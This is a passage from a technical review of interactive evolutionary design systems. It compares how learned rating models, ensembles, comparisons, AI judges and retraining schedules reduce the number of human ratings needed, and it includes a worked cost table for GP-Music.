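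A designer can also use the model only to reject poor candidates and show the rest to a person. Johnson describes programs that do this with basic guidelines. In the earlier example, 1% of candidates are of an unfamiliar kind that people dislike. If the model rejects every candidate it scores below zero, which is about half of them, the unfamiliar kind makes up only 0.7% of the rest. When the model instead picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates, the winner is unfamiliar 97% of the time. However, a filter that removes half of the candidates saves at most half of the ratings.

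Fresh ratings rank second because the best tests of when to collect them used simulated users. *HPSv3++* provides less direct human evidence because it both collected new labels and changed how the preference model learned.

Retraining can correct known mistakes without preventing new ones. When Machado and colleagues trained networks on all 31,000 images that NEvAr had produced, the networks misclassified fewer than three of those images on average. Yet in every round, evolution had produced images that the latest network misclassified.

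Very frequent retraining also has drawbacks. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) discusses design tools that update a model of the user after every interaction and let it guide the generations in between. These tools reduce the user's work but give them less immediate control. They also have to avoid following the user's latest choices too closely or too loosely.

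Mixed evaluation has the best evidence of actual savings, because the thirty people who used the dress-design program had to give far fewer ratings. In the 2005 test by Kamalian and colleagues, adding occasional human ratings to engineering calculations also produced better micromachines than the calculations alone. An earlier version of NEvAr used a fixed formula for beauty but let the user rate images at any stage, and the user's ratings overrode the formula's. Machado and colleagues say this overcame some of the formula's weaknesses, including its restriction to greyscale images.

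The division of work between the user and the model matters as much as the amount. Johnson says Hornby and Bongard's method aims to let the model decide once it is confident enough, so that the user can concentrate on finer distinctions. This works only if the model's confident predictions are correct, but NEvAr's classifiers often made wrong predictions with high confidence.

A model that screens candidates can also hide good ones. According to Johnson, one advantage of human judgement is that people can reward a surprise they would not have asked for. If the model gives an unusual candidate a low score, the person never sees it and so cannot reward it. Wang and colleagues, citing *Subjective Evaluation on the Method for Reduction of IEC User's Fatigue* by Iwashita, Wang and Takagi, warn that their screening network can reduce the variety of the population. Showing a few randomly chosen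 candidates next to the recommended ones would reduce the problem.

### More ratings, ensembles and better inputs

Most of the evidence that more ratings improve a search comes from gold models. Gao and colleagues found a minimum of about 2,000 comparisons, but 700 were enough for simulated robot tasks, probably because it is easier to learn whether a robot is moving forward than whether a written answer is good.

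Adding more human labels can bring only small gains. ImageReward gained little from more prompts, perhaps because it already agreed with annotators almost as often as they agreed with each other. More labels of the wrong kind may not help at all. Fifty ratings of the abstract pictures that Hall and Yaman's program was producing might have revealed more about NIMA's faults than another 50,000 ratings of photographs.

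Ensembles had a larger effect than most other choices, but they rank fifth because that effect was measured with a gold model rather than by people. People might notice faults that all the reward models share, such as overrating lists. An ensemble therefore suits a designer who has varied ratings but too few of them.

Better inputs improved predictions a lot and require no extra work from the rater. *User evaluation prediction models based on conjoint analysis* also reports that models fitted to individual users could simulate their ratings successfully. But NIMA used a pretrained image-recognition network, which supplies the kind of input that worked best for McCormack and Lomas, and the search that relied on it still failed. Better inputs help a model learn from the ratings it has, but they cannot supply ratings of candidates that nobody has judged.

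### Comparisons, general-purpose judges and a common scale

Comparisons worked better than scores on some tasks and worse on others. *Evolutionary Music Tutorial* (Biles, 2004) notes that they worked worse in GP-Music. They worked better for the simulated robots and often helped GPT-5 as a judge. Miyazaki and colleagues chose comparisons because they thought it was hard to give an absolute score to something as abstract as a creature's movement, but they did not test scores.

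Comparisons therefore make sense when raters cannot keep a scale consistent or when scores produce many ties. Designers can save users work by letting them pick favourites from a grid, rather than making them compare every candidate with every other, as GP-Music's users had to.

General-purpose judges rank low because the human tests were disappointing or incomplete. People rated the texts that Bradley and colleagues evolved with an AI judge about the same as texts sampled without evolution. In the experiment with moving creatures, the judge itself often failed to detect progress. Miyazaki and colleagues had it compare creatures from the first and last generations, and counted a tie if its choice changed when the two creatures swapped places. For "adorably" and "solemnly", it produced nearly as many ties as choices of the later creature. Ties were much rarer for "weirdly", "dynamically" and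 "motionlessly".

This check requires no human ratings, so a designer can run it before relying on a judge. Many ties suggest that the judge detects little difference between the options, but people may still disagree with the choices of a judge that rarely ties. The judges in these studies range from a small compressed model to GPT-5, and a stronger judge may do better.

The common rating scale comes last because researchers have tested its specific contribution only with simulated users. But the correction adds little work, because users of such programs already rate the surviving candidates twice. A designer who collects scores over several generations could calculate held-out error with and without the correction and keep whichever version has the lower error.

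### How much human work remains

In GP-Music, the network did more than 99% of the rating if we count the listener's 200 ratings together with the largest unattended run. But collecting those 200 ratings took a complete manual run, so the network could save work only from the second search onwards, and only if the tunes it helped find were good enough.

The next table adds the ratings needed for checking and retraining, assuming that one listener wants the results of one or five searches, the first 200 ratings train the network, and each blind test or retraining session takes 20 ratings. An unattended run lasts 50 generations, so retraining every five generations requires nine sessions.

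| Method | Ratings for one search | Ratings for five searches |
|---|---|---|
| Every search by hand | 200 | 1,000 |
| Network with no further ratings | 200 | 200 |
| Network with a blind test after each search | 220 | 300 |
| Blind test and one retraining session per search | 240 | 400 |
| Blind test and nine retraining sessions per search | 400 | 1,200 |

With one retraining session per search, the listener does 60% less work over five searches. With nine sessions, using the network takes more ratings than searching by hand, however many searches are run, because each search needs as many ratings as a manual one. At ten seconds per tune, five searches with nine sessions each would take 3 hours and 20 minutes of listening, compared with about 2 hours and 47 minutes by hand. The extra work would be worthwhile only if the tunes were better. Nobody has tested how many sessions GP-Music would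 need.

The savings in other cases also depend on the comparison. The dress-design program saved 66% of the ratings when any colour was acceptable. In the fashion search by Wang and colleagues, each person rated 20 images in each of five rounds with or without the network, so the network saved no ratings, though it may have improved the results. Brandizzi and colleagues saved hours compared with rating 100 generations by hand, which few people would have attempted.

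Some searches would be impossible without a rating model. At three to five seconds each, the 5,500 human comparisons for one Atari game take between four and a half and eight hours, but no person could judge all 50 million steps of play.

Machado and colleagues labelled images by their origin, so they needed no human ratings. Producing the images took about four and a half hours per round, and training 30 networks of one design took up to 12 hours. At five seconds per image, a person would have needed about 38 hours to rate the 27,500 images from all 11 rounds.

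Whether ratings are worth collecting also depends on how many people benefit. *HPSv3++* collected 309,000 comparisons before cleaning, all on pictures from one generator. An effort of that size can be worthwhile if many people use the improved generator. A model of one listener's taste has to improve that listener's own searches enough to justify the ratings, and a second listener with different taste would have to start again.
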